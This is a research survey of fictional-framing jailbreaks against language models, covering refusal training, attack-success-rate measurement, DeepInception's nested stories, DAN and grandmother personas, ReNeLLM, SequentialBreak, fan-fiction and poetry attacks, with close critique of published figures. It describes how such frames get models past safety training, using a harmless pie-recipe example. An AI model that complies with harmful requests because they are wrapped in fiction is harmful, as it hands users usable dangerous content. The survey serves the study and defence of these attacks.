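# Nested and multi-turn fictional framing attacks on language models

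## What safety training does and how attack success is measured

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. Many jailbreaks rely on fiction. The user asks for a story, screenplay or thought experiment containing something the model would refuse to provide if asked plainly. Some users put one story inside another, and others work toward the forbidden content step by step over a conversation.

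### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, and at that stage it has little tendency to decline requests. Developers then use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach it to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training.

The simplest version is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out the procedure, developers mix ordinary prompts and their answers with harmful prompts paired with refusals, then adjust the model to minimize

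$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the example answer, and π is the probability the model assigns to each successive piece of that answer, given the prompt and the pieces before it. Training therefore makes the words of a refusal more likely after a harmful prompt. The paper cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which making about 5% of the examples refusals was often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of harmful prompts. The formula has no term for harm, so any rule the model learns has to come from what the refused prompts have in common.

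Developers usually also train the model on preferences. In the standard sequence, described in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A shorter method trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Some developers also train on written reasoning that justifies each decision to help or refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, reasoning-augmented fine-tuning and preference optimization on three open models of eight or nine billion parameters, and found that the choice of method changed how the models computed refusal internally. They wanted refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, did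 not reduce general ability and responded to small corrective edits, but no method achieved all three.

Refusal training can also cause over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the example of a user who asks where to shoot a good photo. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace the problem to the training pairs, from which the model learns to associate certain linguistic cues with refusal, including some harmless ones. Kim and Kim found that the stock refusal sentence encourages this reliance on surface cues. When they trained only on the explanation of why a request is harmful, false refusals fell and safety stayed about the same. According to *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), training models to reason about a user's intent also helps, but only partly. Over-refusal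 matters for fiction because harmless stories, such as crime novels, are often full of alarming words. A model that relies on surface cues may also comply with a harmful request that lacks them.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method used for OpenAI's GPT-5 that focuses on whether the model's answer is safe rather than whether the request is. The training reward penalizes unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards help that stays within the safety limits. The paper reports that GPT-5 was safer than the earlier model o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and that its remaining failures were less severe. In principle, this method should work well with fiction, because dangerous instructions are just as visible in a villain's speech as in a numbered list.

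### The request and the frame

An attacking prompt has two parts that can vary separately. The request is the content the user wants. The fictional frame is the persona, scenario and instructions placed around the request so that it reads as part of a story, role or hypothetical. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, base their taxonomy on this separation. They hold the request fixed and identify six other parts of the text that an attacker can change. A fictional frame changes one of these, the situation, which is the world or role within which the model decides whether to comply.

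A language model should be able to take fictional framing into account. A false sentence in a novel is not a lie, because the novelist is not asserting it. A murderer in a crime story may boast, threaten and hold vile opinions that the author does not endorse. A model that refused to write such a character would protect nobody and would be of little use to writers. Developers therefore cannot solve the problem of fictional framing attacks by training a model to treat all fiction as a trick.

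A fictional frame can change whether a statement is sincere or endorsed, but it doesn't change whether instructions work. A reader can copy the steps out of a character's dialogue and follow them. A reasonable test is whether the passage, taken out of the story, would serve the user as well as a direct answer. Most fiction would not, because a scene needs a character to seem competent but seldom needs the quantities. Technical thrillers are harder to judge because accurate detail is part of their appeal. Fiction can also do harm without containing instructions, as when a cruel story about a real, named neighbour injures that neighbour.

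A harmless example shows the forms this attack takes. Suppose a bakery tells its chat assistant to keep its pie recipe secret. A customer asks for the recipe, and the model declines. The customer then tries a fictional frame, asking for a short story in which an old baker teaches an apprentice to make the pie, with the lesson written out. In a nested version, the customer asks for a story about travellers telling tales at an inn, and one of the tales is about the baker, so the recipe appears in a story within a story. A multi-turn version spreads the request over several turns, each made up of one user message and the model's reply, and may not involve a story. The customer chats about pies in general, then about this bakery's pie, asking for slightly more in each message. After enough turns, the customer may have most of the recipe without having asked for it outright.

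Single-story, nested-story and gradual multi-turn attacks should all be judged by whether the user can now do the harmful task the model was trained not to help with. If a character only hints at the method without giving usable details, the attack has not succeeded.

Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's own safety training. They use "prompt injection" for attacker text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. The bakery's instruction to keep its pie recipe secret is one of these, so the pie example is strictly a case of prompt injection. Here the recipe stands in for content that safety training forbids. The two categories overlap, and the same fictional frames appear in both.

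### DAN, the grandmother and the families of jailbreaks

The first jailbreaks were written by hand, and the early examples cited in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) date from 2022 and 2023. Two from that period became famous. "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", had the model play a persona free of its usual restrictions. The grandmother story had it play a dead grandmother who used to recite the forbidden information at bedtime, which also gave it an affectionate reason to recite it. *Evaluation empirique de la sécurisation et de l'alignement de ChatGPT et Gemini* (2025) describes a version of this story and suggests that the model prioritizes the scenario over a literal reading of the instructions. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), later techniques disguised the format of the request or shaped the model's behaviour gradually over many turns.

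Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sort prompt-based jailbreaks into seven families according to how they work:

- impersonation and fictional scenarios
- privilege escalation, such as a claim that the model is running in an unrestricted mode
- persuasion
- cognitive overload
- encoding and obfuscation
- conflicting goals
- data poisoning, which here means corrupting the context of the conversation

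Fictional framing belongs to the first family, along with role play and "benign context framing", which presents a request as research, an experiment or a game. Escalation belongs to the last family, where it is called "incremental poisoning". DAN belongs to two families because it combines fiction with conflicting goals.

The same researchers had 48 master's students in Rome attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, in two-hour sessions. They labelled the 1,364 conversations by hand. Techniques from the fictional family appeared in 696 conversations, and 105 of those succeeded, or 15.1%. Data poisoning succeeded in 17.2% of the conversations that used it. Plain requests with no technique succeeded in 7 of 110 conversations, or 6.4%, and DAN prompts succeeded in 7 of 22, or 31.8%.

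These figures are weak evidence about stories in particular. The organizers gave different groups different tasks, the students picked their own techniques, and most conversations mixed several of them, so the gap between 15.1% and 6.4% does not isolate the effect of a frame. The family is also very broad. Role play appeared 331 times as a component of combined attacks, and in 240 of those cases the model was playing an alternative AI rather than a character in a plot.

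Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks differently. Their "scenario framing" class covers personas, simulations, fiction and hypotheticals, and games, but they count a claimed real-world purpose, such as research, as social engineering. They treat the division into turns as a matter of delivery and label each turn separately. This is more useful for the attacks discussed here, because a user can tell a story in one message or in ten, and can escalate without any story. Keeping framing and delivery separate therefore helps when interpreting a success rate.

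### The attack success rate

Researchers summarize how well a jailbreak works by its attack success rate (ASR). They choose a set of N forbidden requests and apply the attack to each. The target model, meaning the model under attack, produces a reply. A judge, which may be a person or another model, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the reply counts as harmful compliance:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(R_i, P_i)$$

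P_i is the i-th request, R_i is the reply to the attack built from it, and J is the judge's verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no. If J is 1 for 30 out of 100 requests, the ASR is 30%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the figure is normally the share of requests for which the attacker got what they wanted, however many attacks that took.

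Papers on these attacks often use four collections of forbidden requests. AdvBench (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, 2023) has about 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions, and counts a reply as a success if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 behaviours, 110 of them involving images, and a standard procedure for running and scoring attacks. JailbreakBench (Chao and colleagues) pairs 100 harmful behaviours with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, so a test can also show whether a model refuses harmless requests. StrongREJECT (Souly, Lu and colleagues, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, 2024) has 313 forbidden prompts with checkable answers and grades how useful each reply would be to an attacker.

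An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured, including which requests were used. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison by Chu and colleagues and found that they included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. The comparison had reported that one model, Vicuna 7B, complied with 52% of the full set without any attack. Much of that compliance may have been appropriate answers to requests the model didn't need to refuse.

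The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a single attempt at some request succeeds with probability p, the attacker tries K times independently, and one success is enough. The chance of success becomes

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With p at 1% and K at 392, the chance of at least one success is 98%. Huang and colleagues had reported an ASR of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival on Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that the 89% counted the best of 392 replies per request, while the 31% used only one. They then ran each of the 160 prompts 50 times on the smaller Llama 2 7B, without a jailbreak, and reached an ASR of 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had scored 88% on that model, under a slightly different judge. These figures don't measure how vulnerable current models are, but the same arithmetic applies to any model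 whose replies vary.

Multi-turn attacks are also hard to compare with single-prompt attacks. In a ten-turn conversation the attacker has ten replies to read and react to, so researchers have to state how many tries the single prompt had. Ulurmak and Kurban also ask them to report the stopping rule, because success per attempt, success at any point and time to the first success are different quantities.

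The ASR also depends on the judge, because judges disagree about the same replies. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum length of the target model's replies moved the ASR by up to 30% when the judge was a simple search for set phrases.

Finally, someone has to decide how much compliance is enough. Many early studies counted any reply that was not an explicit refusal. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic, and got replies that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own score is

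$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. Take the story in which the baker mutters about butter. The model did not refuse, so the older rule records a success. A grader might give the story 0 for specific information and 0.5 for being convincing, which makes 0.25. To turn that into a yes or a no, a researcher needs a threshold, and at 0.5 the story counts as a failed attack.

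## Stories nested inside stories

DeepInception, which a team led from Hong Kong Baptist University released in 2023, is the best-known attack that nests one story inside another. It requires only a single message and no knowledge of the target model's internals. Researchers still use it as a point of comparison. For example, *Safety Paradox* (2026) includes it among the older attacks in its tests on models as recent as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

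The attacker asks for a story whose characters invent their own stories, and so on through several layers. If the attacker wanted a bakery's pie recipe, for example, the characters at each layer would contribute something towards it, and the model would then combine these contributions. The attacker writes very little, because the target model produces the characters, the inner stories and the content.

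### The comparison with Milgram's experiment

*DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) draws on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants, acting as teachers, to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know that, and 65% were willing to give shocks that could have been dangerous. Li and colleagues compare the attacker to the experimenter, the target model to the teacher and the generated story to the learner. In their view, the layers of a nested story lead a model along gradually, as the experimenter's series of prompts and justifications did with the participants. They call this "hypnotizing" the model into a relaxed state in which it loses sight of its limits.

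The comparison to Milgram's experiments is loose. His participants obeyed an authority while believing that a real person was in pain, whereas a nested story gives the model grounds to treat the harm as imaginary. The paper's experiments vary the scene, the layers and the characters, but not authority, so they cannot show that authority matters. The appendix also offers a simpler explanation, which is that a model may treat a crime as part of the plot and follow the surface instructions without detecting that the content would be just as harmful outside the story. This explanation doesn't depend on hypnosis, and it applies equally well to a story with one layer.

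### What the formula explains

Li and colleagues also state their idea as a formula. Let X be the plain request, X′ the instructions for the nested story, H′ the fiction that the model writes along the way and H the forbidden content. Then

$$p(H, H' \mid X, X') = p(H \mid H', X, X')\cdot p(H' \mid X, X')$$

The left side is the probability that the model writes both the story and the forbidden content. The right side is the probability of the content given the story, multiplied by the probability of the story. They claim that a suitable story can make p(H | H′, X, X′) large even if p(H | X), the probability of the content after a plain request, is arbitrarily small.

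The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any two pieces of text. If a model writes the baker's story 90% of the time and then gives the recipe in half of those cases, the chance of both is 45%. If the story instead made the model more likely to refuse, so that it gave the recipe in only 1% of those cases, the equation would still hold and the chance would be 0.9%. The equation therefore restates the result without explaining it. An explanation has to show that the story raises the probability of the content. Li and colleagues support that claim by citing Milgram's experiment, which is no evidence about language models.

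They did, however, try to measure the effect. They used perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text y predictable after a text x:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big)$$

The harmful texts came from Vicuna, an open model. The researchers placed each one after Llama-2's reply to a nested story, after its reply to a persuasion attack called PAP and after its reply to the plain request. Perplexity was lowest after the nested story, as they had predicted.

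This comparison is flawed because the replies that came before the harmful text were not equally harmful. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 is a refusal, Llama-2's replies had an average harmfulness of 2.26 for the nested story, 1.31 for PAP and 1.00 for the plain request. In the plain condition, the harmful text followed a refusal, where it would be surprising in any conversation, whereas the nested replies already contained some harmful material. The measurement shows that harmful text is more predictable after partial compliance than after a refusal. Testing whether nesting contributes anything would require comparing the nested story with a single-layer story of the same length and similar content.

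### What DeepInception achieved

The main test used AdvBench requests, with duplicates removed, on models from 2023 and 2024. The reported harmfulness was 71.2% for Vicuna, 69.6% for Falcon, 55.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.4% for GPT-4o, 42.8% for Llama-2 and 41.6% for GPT-4. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5, and Li and colleagues reported the average grade as a percentage. Such numbers are not ASRs, although later papers often list the two together. A model that refused every request would apparently score 20%, which recurs throughout their results for failed attacks.

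It is possible to work out how many full successes these averages allow. If the average grade is m and every reply that fell short of a 5 was a refusal, the share of 5s is

$$s = \frac{m-1}{4}$$

GPT-4's 41.6% is an average grade of 2.08, so at most 27% of its replies can have earned a 5. The maximum is 33% for GPT-4o and 64% for Vicuna. The true shares are lower if any replies were partly harmful, because those replies also raise the average. These are still serious failure rates for the time, since the models would have refused most plain requests, but they are well below what the published percentages suggest.

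The attack did much worse on another set of requests, Jailbench. The nested template scored between 21.6% and 22.8% on Llama-3 8B and 70B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, close to the score for refusing everything. The drop is clearest on GPT-3.5, where the same template had scored 55.6% with the AdvBench requests. PAP scored higher than the template on all five models. An extended version called AutoInception, in which an attacker model asks follow-up questions over several turns, reached 69.9% on GPT-3.5 and 57.4% on GPT-4o, but PAP still scored higher on Llama-3 8B.

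A short safety reminder roughly halved the original attack's AdvBench score on GPT-4 (from 41.6% to 21.6%) and Llama-2 (from 42.8% to 20.0%), although GPT-3.5's score rose slightly. Li and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the reminder fails in general.

Li and colleagues also ran the replies through two automatic filters, which rated most of them safe. OpenAI's moderation tool passed all of GPT-4's replies, and LlamaGuard, an open safety classifier, passed 96.9% of them. They take this as evidence that nested fiction evades filters, but it could also mean that many of the replies contained little of practical use. The filters passed at least 90% even of the replies with the top grade, so either the filters missed many harmful replies or the grades were too high.

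The one example from o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, makes the second possibility plausible. Given a request for a way to cut down a stop sign, the model's characters proposed a robotic arm with a "nanotechnology-enhanced blade", which would not help a vandal. Usage limits prevented a larger test on o1.

### Whether the effect lasts

Li and colleagues claim that a model remains easier to jailbreak after the nested story is over. Later in the same conversation, they sent each model new forbidden requests in plain words, and they reported that the replies became more harmful than the first. In their results, only Falcon's figure rose, from 69.6% to 70.9% after two plain requests and 73.4% after five. After two plain requests, the figure fell from 71.2% to 50.9% for Vicuna, from 55.6% to 31.9% for GPT-3.5, from 42.8% to 27.6% for Llama-2 and from 41.6% to 27.2% for GPT-4.

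Averaging may explain the remaining harm. The paper does not make clear whether the later figures include the first reply. If they do, a GPT-3.5 that complied with the nested story and then refused both plain requests, scoring 20% for each refusal, would average (55.6 + 20 + 20)/3 = 31.9%, exactly the reported figure. The same calculation also matches the reported 27.6% for Llama-2 and 27.2% for GPT-4. On this reading, all three models went back to refusing as soon as the story stopped. With five plain requests, the calculation implies that the later replies averaged about 26%, slightly above the score for a flat refusal.

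In a second experiment, the follow-up questions stayed on the subject of the story. Over three questions, GPT-4's score rose from 24% to 53% and GPT-3.5's from 40% to 52%. The experiments give little support for a lasting hypnotized state. A model will often extend a partly harmful story it has been given, which is itself a concern, but most of the models became much more resistant when the user moved to an unrelated request.

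### Other attacks called nested

Papers on several later attacks also use the word "nesting", usually for something simpler. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2023; published at NAACL 2024) introduced ReNeLLM. An attacker model first rewrites the forbidden request so that it looks different but means the same, then places it inside an unfinished piece of code, a half-empty table or a passage to continue. ReNeLLM uses only one of these frames at a time, and only the passage is a story.

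One ReNeLLM prompt per request succeeded on 86.9% of the 520 AdvBench requests against GPT-3.5, 58.9% against GPT-4, 69.6% against Claude 2 and 51.2% against Llama-2 7B. GPT-4 judged whether each attack had succeeded. With six prompts per request, counting any success, all four rates rose above 95%. Repetition alone could account for the rise. Six independent tries, each with a 51.2% chance of success, would succeed at least once 98.6% of the time, which is higher than the 95.8% measured for Llama-2 7B.

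Ding and colleagues also tested the parts of the attack separately. Two kinds of rewriting, each used alone, succeeded on less than 2% of requests on every model. The code frame alone, around the request in its original words, had very different effects:

| Target model | Code frame alone | Full ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95.4% | 86.9% |
| Claude 1 | 62.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 14.8% | 58.9% |
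| Claude 2 | 11.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.6% | 51.2% |

A single frame was therefore enough to get past GPT-3.5's refusal training, but it had almost no effect on Llama-2 until the wording of the request also changed.

Two further results bear on why training fails to carry over. GPT-4 classified about nine in ten ReNeLLM prompts as harmful, yet it complied with more than half of them when asked to carry them out. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2 13B to refuse harmful requests in the code frame. The refusals it learned carried over to the table frame, which resembles code, and attack success there fell from 100% to 0%. They mostly did not carry over to the story frame, where attack success was still 88.1%.

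Saiem, Shanto and colleagues (2025) describe *SequentialBreak*, an attack that puts one forbidden request among several harmless ones in a single message. The list may appear as exam questions, an unfinished dialogue or the levels of a game. They tested it with JailbreakBench requests on four open models and on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and reported high success on all of them. Although they describe the harmful request as nested, it sits beside the others rather than inside them.

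Xu, Gao and Dou (2025) present RTS-Attack in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Semantically Relevant Nested Scenarios with Targeted Toxic Knowledge*. They argue that safety training is insensitive to scenarios that closely match the subject of the request and already contain some harmful knowledge. In a pilot on 20 requests, an unrelated scenario did not help and may have weakened the attack, a related one raised the success rate, and a related one with harmful details raised it most. The full attack has an attacker model write a short factual-sounding report and then asks the target model to work from it. On six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, it reached attack success rates between 94% and 99%.

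The scenario alone did much less than these rates suggest. When Xu and colleagues kept the scenario but left the forbidden request in plain words, success fell to between 4% and 10%. The models noticed a harmful request inside a closely related scenario when the request was explicit, but the full attack replaces it with a neutral-looking task. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that models are poor at recognizing harm when no sentence in the prompt asks for it openly.

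The attacker model also supplies part of the harmful material before the target model responds, so some of what the judge marked as harmful may have expanded on what the attacker already had. Fiction had no special advantage. On a set of 50 requests, the factual report succeeded 94% of the time, myth 86% and science fiction 84%, a difference of four or five requests.

### Whether depth matters

Only DeepInception among these four attacks puts fictional scenes inside fictional scenes, so most of the success credited to nested scenarios is not evidence about the effect of depth. None of the available tests isolates that effect, which would require changing only the number of layers while keeping the request, genre, length and instructions fixed.

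Li and colleagues found that replies became more harmful as the number of layers rose from one to a handful. With too many layers, the replies sometimes drifted from the original aim. Adding characters made the attack more effective in some cases. On Llama-2, combining a scene with layers worked better than using either alone. The results are reported as charts of average grades. Each extra layer also made the story longer and gave the model more chances to add material. The complete template has a further advantage over its parts because it includes a more direct request for practical detail.

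*Feint and Attack* (2024), by a separate team, found a similar curve when it varied the number of layers in its own attack on Llama-2 7B. Success rose sharply over the first few layers, levelled off and then declined, which the paper attributes to noise and redundancy in very deep prompts. Damianakis and Psounis list the same weakness for DeepInception, along with its sensitivity to the choice of scene. The two teams' results are some evidence that moderate nesting helps against Llama-2, but that model dates from 2023, and neither team separated the effect of depth from that of length.

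The gain from extra layers may come from the prompt's length or the amount of harmless material in it, and may have little to do with nesting. An earlier version of *SequentialBreak* (2024) varied the number of levels in its game scenario. From the fewest levels to the most, the attack success rate rose from 57% to 78% on Llama-3 and from 65% to 94% on Gemma-2. The levels of that game follow one another, so adding them makes the prompt longer without nesting it more deeply.

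The most recent evidence counts against deeper nesting. In *Voices Across Registers*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested prompts written in the styles of fan fiction, with and without added structures from older attacks. Across eight models, the attack success rate was 76.9% for the style prompts alone and 57.2% when a nested structure was added. A single well-made scene can therefore far outperform a nested one. The result doesn't prove that nesting always hurts, because the added layers may have left less room for the style in these short prompts.

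One of the twelve styles was a story told by a character within a story. In a separate comparison, it succeeded on 82.4% of requests, above the average of 78.6% for all twelve but below letters and diaries at 83.6% and screenplays, which had no inner story, at 89.4%. The evidence so far suggests that the presence and kind of frame matter more than the number of layers, and that any benefit from depth is limited to a few older models.

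### The old template in 2026

Luo and colleagues also reran the DeepInception template as a baseline on requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench. They counted an attack as a success if at least two of four automatic judges classified it as one.

| Target model | HarmBench requests | JailbreakBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 49% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38% | 40% |
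| Gemma-4-E4B | 29% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 10% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 5% |

The template still works on many requests to the two Llama models, which date from 2024. Newer models are not uniformly safe. The template succeeded several times as often on Gemma 4 as on Qwen3.5, although both are families of small open models from 2026. A developer's training choices seem to matter at least as much as the year of release.

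The figures for Gemini and DeepSeek are less certain than the others because the researchers tested these two models on only subsets of the 290 requests they used for each of the six small models. Every baseline rate for the two is a multiple of 10% on HarmBench and of 5% on JailbreakBench, which suggests about 10 and 20 requests. If so, the template succeeded once in 30 attempts on Gemini and six times in 30 on DeepSeek. If those requests were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 17% for Gemini, and anywhere from about 8% to 39% for DeepSeek.

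Developers may have trained their models to recognize the well-known template, which Luo and colleagues suspect is why old attacks usually stop working. In a control that tests this idea, they had a model reword each old template while keeping its structure. The reworded nested story did slightly better than the original on Llama-3.1-8B, at 77% and 80%. It failed every time on Gemini and succeeded about once in 30 attempts on DeepSeek. Recognizing the exact wording cannot easily explain these failures. Gemini may have learned to recognize the nested structure itself. DeepSeek often returned empty replies to other long prompts in the study, so a filter on incoming messages could be responsible for its failures.

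The 70% figure for Llama-3.1-8B is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues list DeepInception at 14.2% on the same model, a figure they took from earlier papers. Those papers used AdvBench requests and counted only replies with the top grade of 5, so the requests and the standard of success both differ from those behind the 70%. Until someone runs both tests on the same replies, the template's success rate on this model could be anywhere from modest to high.

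## Screenplays, genre fiction and hypotheticals in a single prompt

A prompt can disguise a request with a single piece of fiction in a particular register (a recognizable style of writing), such as a screenplay, a diary or a folktale. A customer who wants the bakery's secret pie recipe might ask for a page of film script in which the baker makes the pie on camera, or for a letter home from the apprentice. Such prompts resemble those that novelists and hobbyists send every day, so they are harder for a model to detect than a template that has circulated online for years.

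It is difficult to test whether the register itself matters, because rewriting a request in another register usually also makes it longer, changes its vocabulary and makes the harmful act less explicit. Any of these changes might get the request past refusal training.

### Twelve genres of fan fiction

Luo and colleagues, whose prompts worked less well with nesting, designed their main experiments to separate these effects. They took twelve genres from Archive of Our Own, a large public archive of fan fiction. Some are forms, such as screenplays and stories told in letters, while others are plots, such as enemies who become lovers, or settings, such as a coffee shop. For each of 290 forbidden requests, a language model read short passages from a genre and wrote a prompt asking for a scene in the same voice, in which a character carries out the forbidden act. The researchers sent each prompt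 to the target model once and did not adapt the attack to its reply.

Each request came in 24 versions: the twelve registers, six older attack templates and a length-matched rewrite of each template. The older templates included DeepInception, an unrestricted persona and a request for the answer in verse. None of the versions was the plain request, so the experiment compares the registers with older attacks but not with no attack. Requiring two of the four judges to agree gave the registers a higher average than any single judge did.

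The ASR averaged 73.1% for the registers and 27.8% for the older templates.

| Target model | Older templates | Fan fiction registers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3% | 90.7% | 5.91 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19.8% | 90.2% | 4.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2% | 83.0% | 2.43 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 29.4% | 72.8% | 2.48 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 26.0% | 68.6% | 2.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.3% | 66.4% | 3.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.3% | 56.7% | 1.06 |
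| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1% | 56.1% | 2.15 |

The paper's headline ratio of 3.11 is the average of the eight ratios in the last column, and the two Qwen models raise that average. Dividing one average success rate by the other gives 2.63.

Luo and colleagues say the ratio is largest on weakly aligned models, but that description doesn't fit Qwen3.5-9B. Of the eight models, the older templates succeeded least often on it, and the registers succeeded most often. Someone who tested only with known attacks would have ranked it the safest of the eight.

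The gain also varied with the kind of harm. For physical harm, the average rose from 9.4% with the older templates to 59.6% with the registers. For expert advice, such as unlicensed legal or medical guidance, it rose only from 46.0% to 63.7%. Luo and colleagues think that refusal depends more on keywords when a request involves physical harm, and that a scene avoids those keywords. The pattern fits this explanation, but they did not measure how much refusal depends on keywords in each category.

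### Separating register from length and structure

The reworded templates that tested whether models recognize exact wording were also matched for length, so they test whether the registers did better only because their prompts differed in length from the old templates. With length matched, the average ratio fell from 3.11 to 2.21. The older templates' rate rose from about 28% to about 35%, still less than half the registers' rate.

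One of the six templates, which Luo and colleagues call narrative mimicry, is an important exception to the average. It already asks for a realistic scene with dialogue. After the rewrite, its success rate rose from 36% to 66% on HarmBench requests and from 42% to 72% on JailbreakBench requests. The registers averaged 74% and 72%, so an ordinary story prompt rewritten by a capable model did almost as well as fan fiction.

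On the six open models, which received all 290 requests, the registers still scored roughly 7 to 12 percentage points higher than this rewritten story. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rewritten story scored higher, with 90% on both sets of requests compared with 67% and 51% for the registers. The rewriting instructions also asked for more vivid and polished prose, so the rise from 36% to 66% cannot be attributed to length. Any well-written request for a scene might produce much of the effect that the study attributes to register.

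In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues combined each of the twelve registers with each of seven structures, six taken from the older attack templates and one with no added structure, for 84 combinations. Within a register, the instructions to the model writing the prompts differed by a single line. Readers can average over registers to see the effect of structure, or over structures to see the effect of register.

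Prompts with no added structure succeeded 76.9% of the time. Of the six structures, only narrative mimicry raised that rate, to 83.4%, and the other five lowered it, which suggests that the older structures were not what made the prompts succeed. The persona template succeeded 14.3% of the time alone and 75.2% in a fan fiction register, slightly less than the register did without the persona. Asking for a sonnet lowered success to 60.1%, almost as large a drop as nesting caused.

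The researchers also fitted a statistical model that estimates the effects of register and length together. In simplified form it is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bR + c\log L$$

Here p is the probability of success, R is 1 for a fan fiction prompt and 0 otherwise, and L is the prompt's length in characters. The pooled estimates were b = 1.80 and c = 1.06. At a fixed length, the odds of success were about six times higher for fan fiction prompts, enough to raise a 28% chance to 70%. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the length multiplied the odds by about two.

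Luo and colleagues also report that the register coefficient is 1.70 times the length coefficient, c. That comparison has little meaning, because c depends on the base of the logarithm. With base 10, c would be 2.44 and length would look like the larger effect. The sixfold increase in the odds doesn't depend on the base, so it is the better summary. Among the fan fiction prompts alone, success was flat over most of the range of lengths.

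The best evidence that style itself matters is the difference in success between the twelve registers, since every register prompt went through the same procedure with the same requests. Screenplays succeeded most often and enemies-to-lovers stories least often. Screenplays also led in the separate set of prompts mentioned earlier, which opened a four-turn version of the attack. The weakest register in that set succeeded 67.9% of the time. The paper suggests that a model takes a script's layout as a sign of a creative project, but it does not test this, for instance by comparing the same scene with and without the layout.

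To check that the registers were distinct, the researchers used a simple classifier based on short sequences of characters. It identified the register of a new prompt 98.6% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. However, several of the paper's example prompts name their genre, so the classifier may have learned to recognize those names. Its accuracy fell to 38.6% when it used only general measures such as sentence length and punctuation.

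The results for Gemini and DeepSeek are much less precise than those for the other models, because each received only about 30 requests. Their results for each kind of harm appear to be based on just two requests, since the rates are multiples of one twelfth for the six templates and one twenty-fourth for the twelve registers. Gemini seemed to resist fraud requests better in a fan fiction register than in the older templates, with attacks succeeding 38% of the time rather than 58%, but so few requests provide very little evidence of a real difference.

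The overall advantage of registers on Gemini is better supported, with the 95% confidence interval for the ratio running from 1.57 to 3.11. On DeepSeek the interval runs from 0.89 to 1.29, so the study does not show that registers work better there than the old templates. The researchers counted DeepSeek's many empty replies as failures.

### Poems and the words they replace

Icaro Lab, a research group in Rome, had earlier studied one register, poetry, in more detail. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 forbidden requests as short poems, each ending in an explicit instruction, and sent them to 25 models. The average attack success rate was 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with all 20 poems, GPT-5 with two and the smaller GPT-5 nano with none.

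In a stronger test from the same study, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful prompts into verse. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The researchers gave every target model both versions, and the attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time in prose and 43.1% in verse. The choice of requests cannot explain the difference, because both versions made the same requests. The success rate rose in all twelve categories of harm.

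The title calls the attack universal, which overstates the result. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied slightly less often with verse than with prose (0.6% against 2.3%), and GPT-5 nano complied less than 2% of the time with either.

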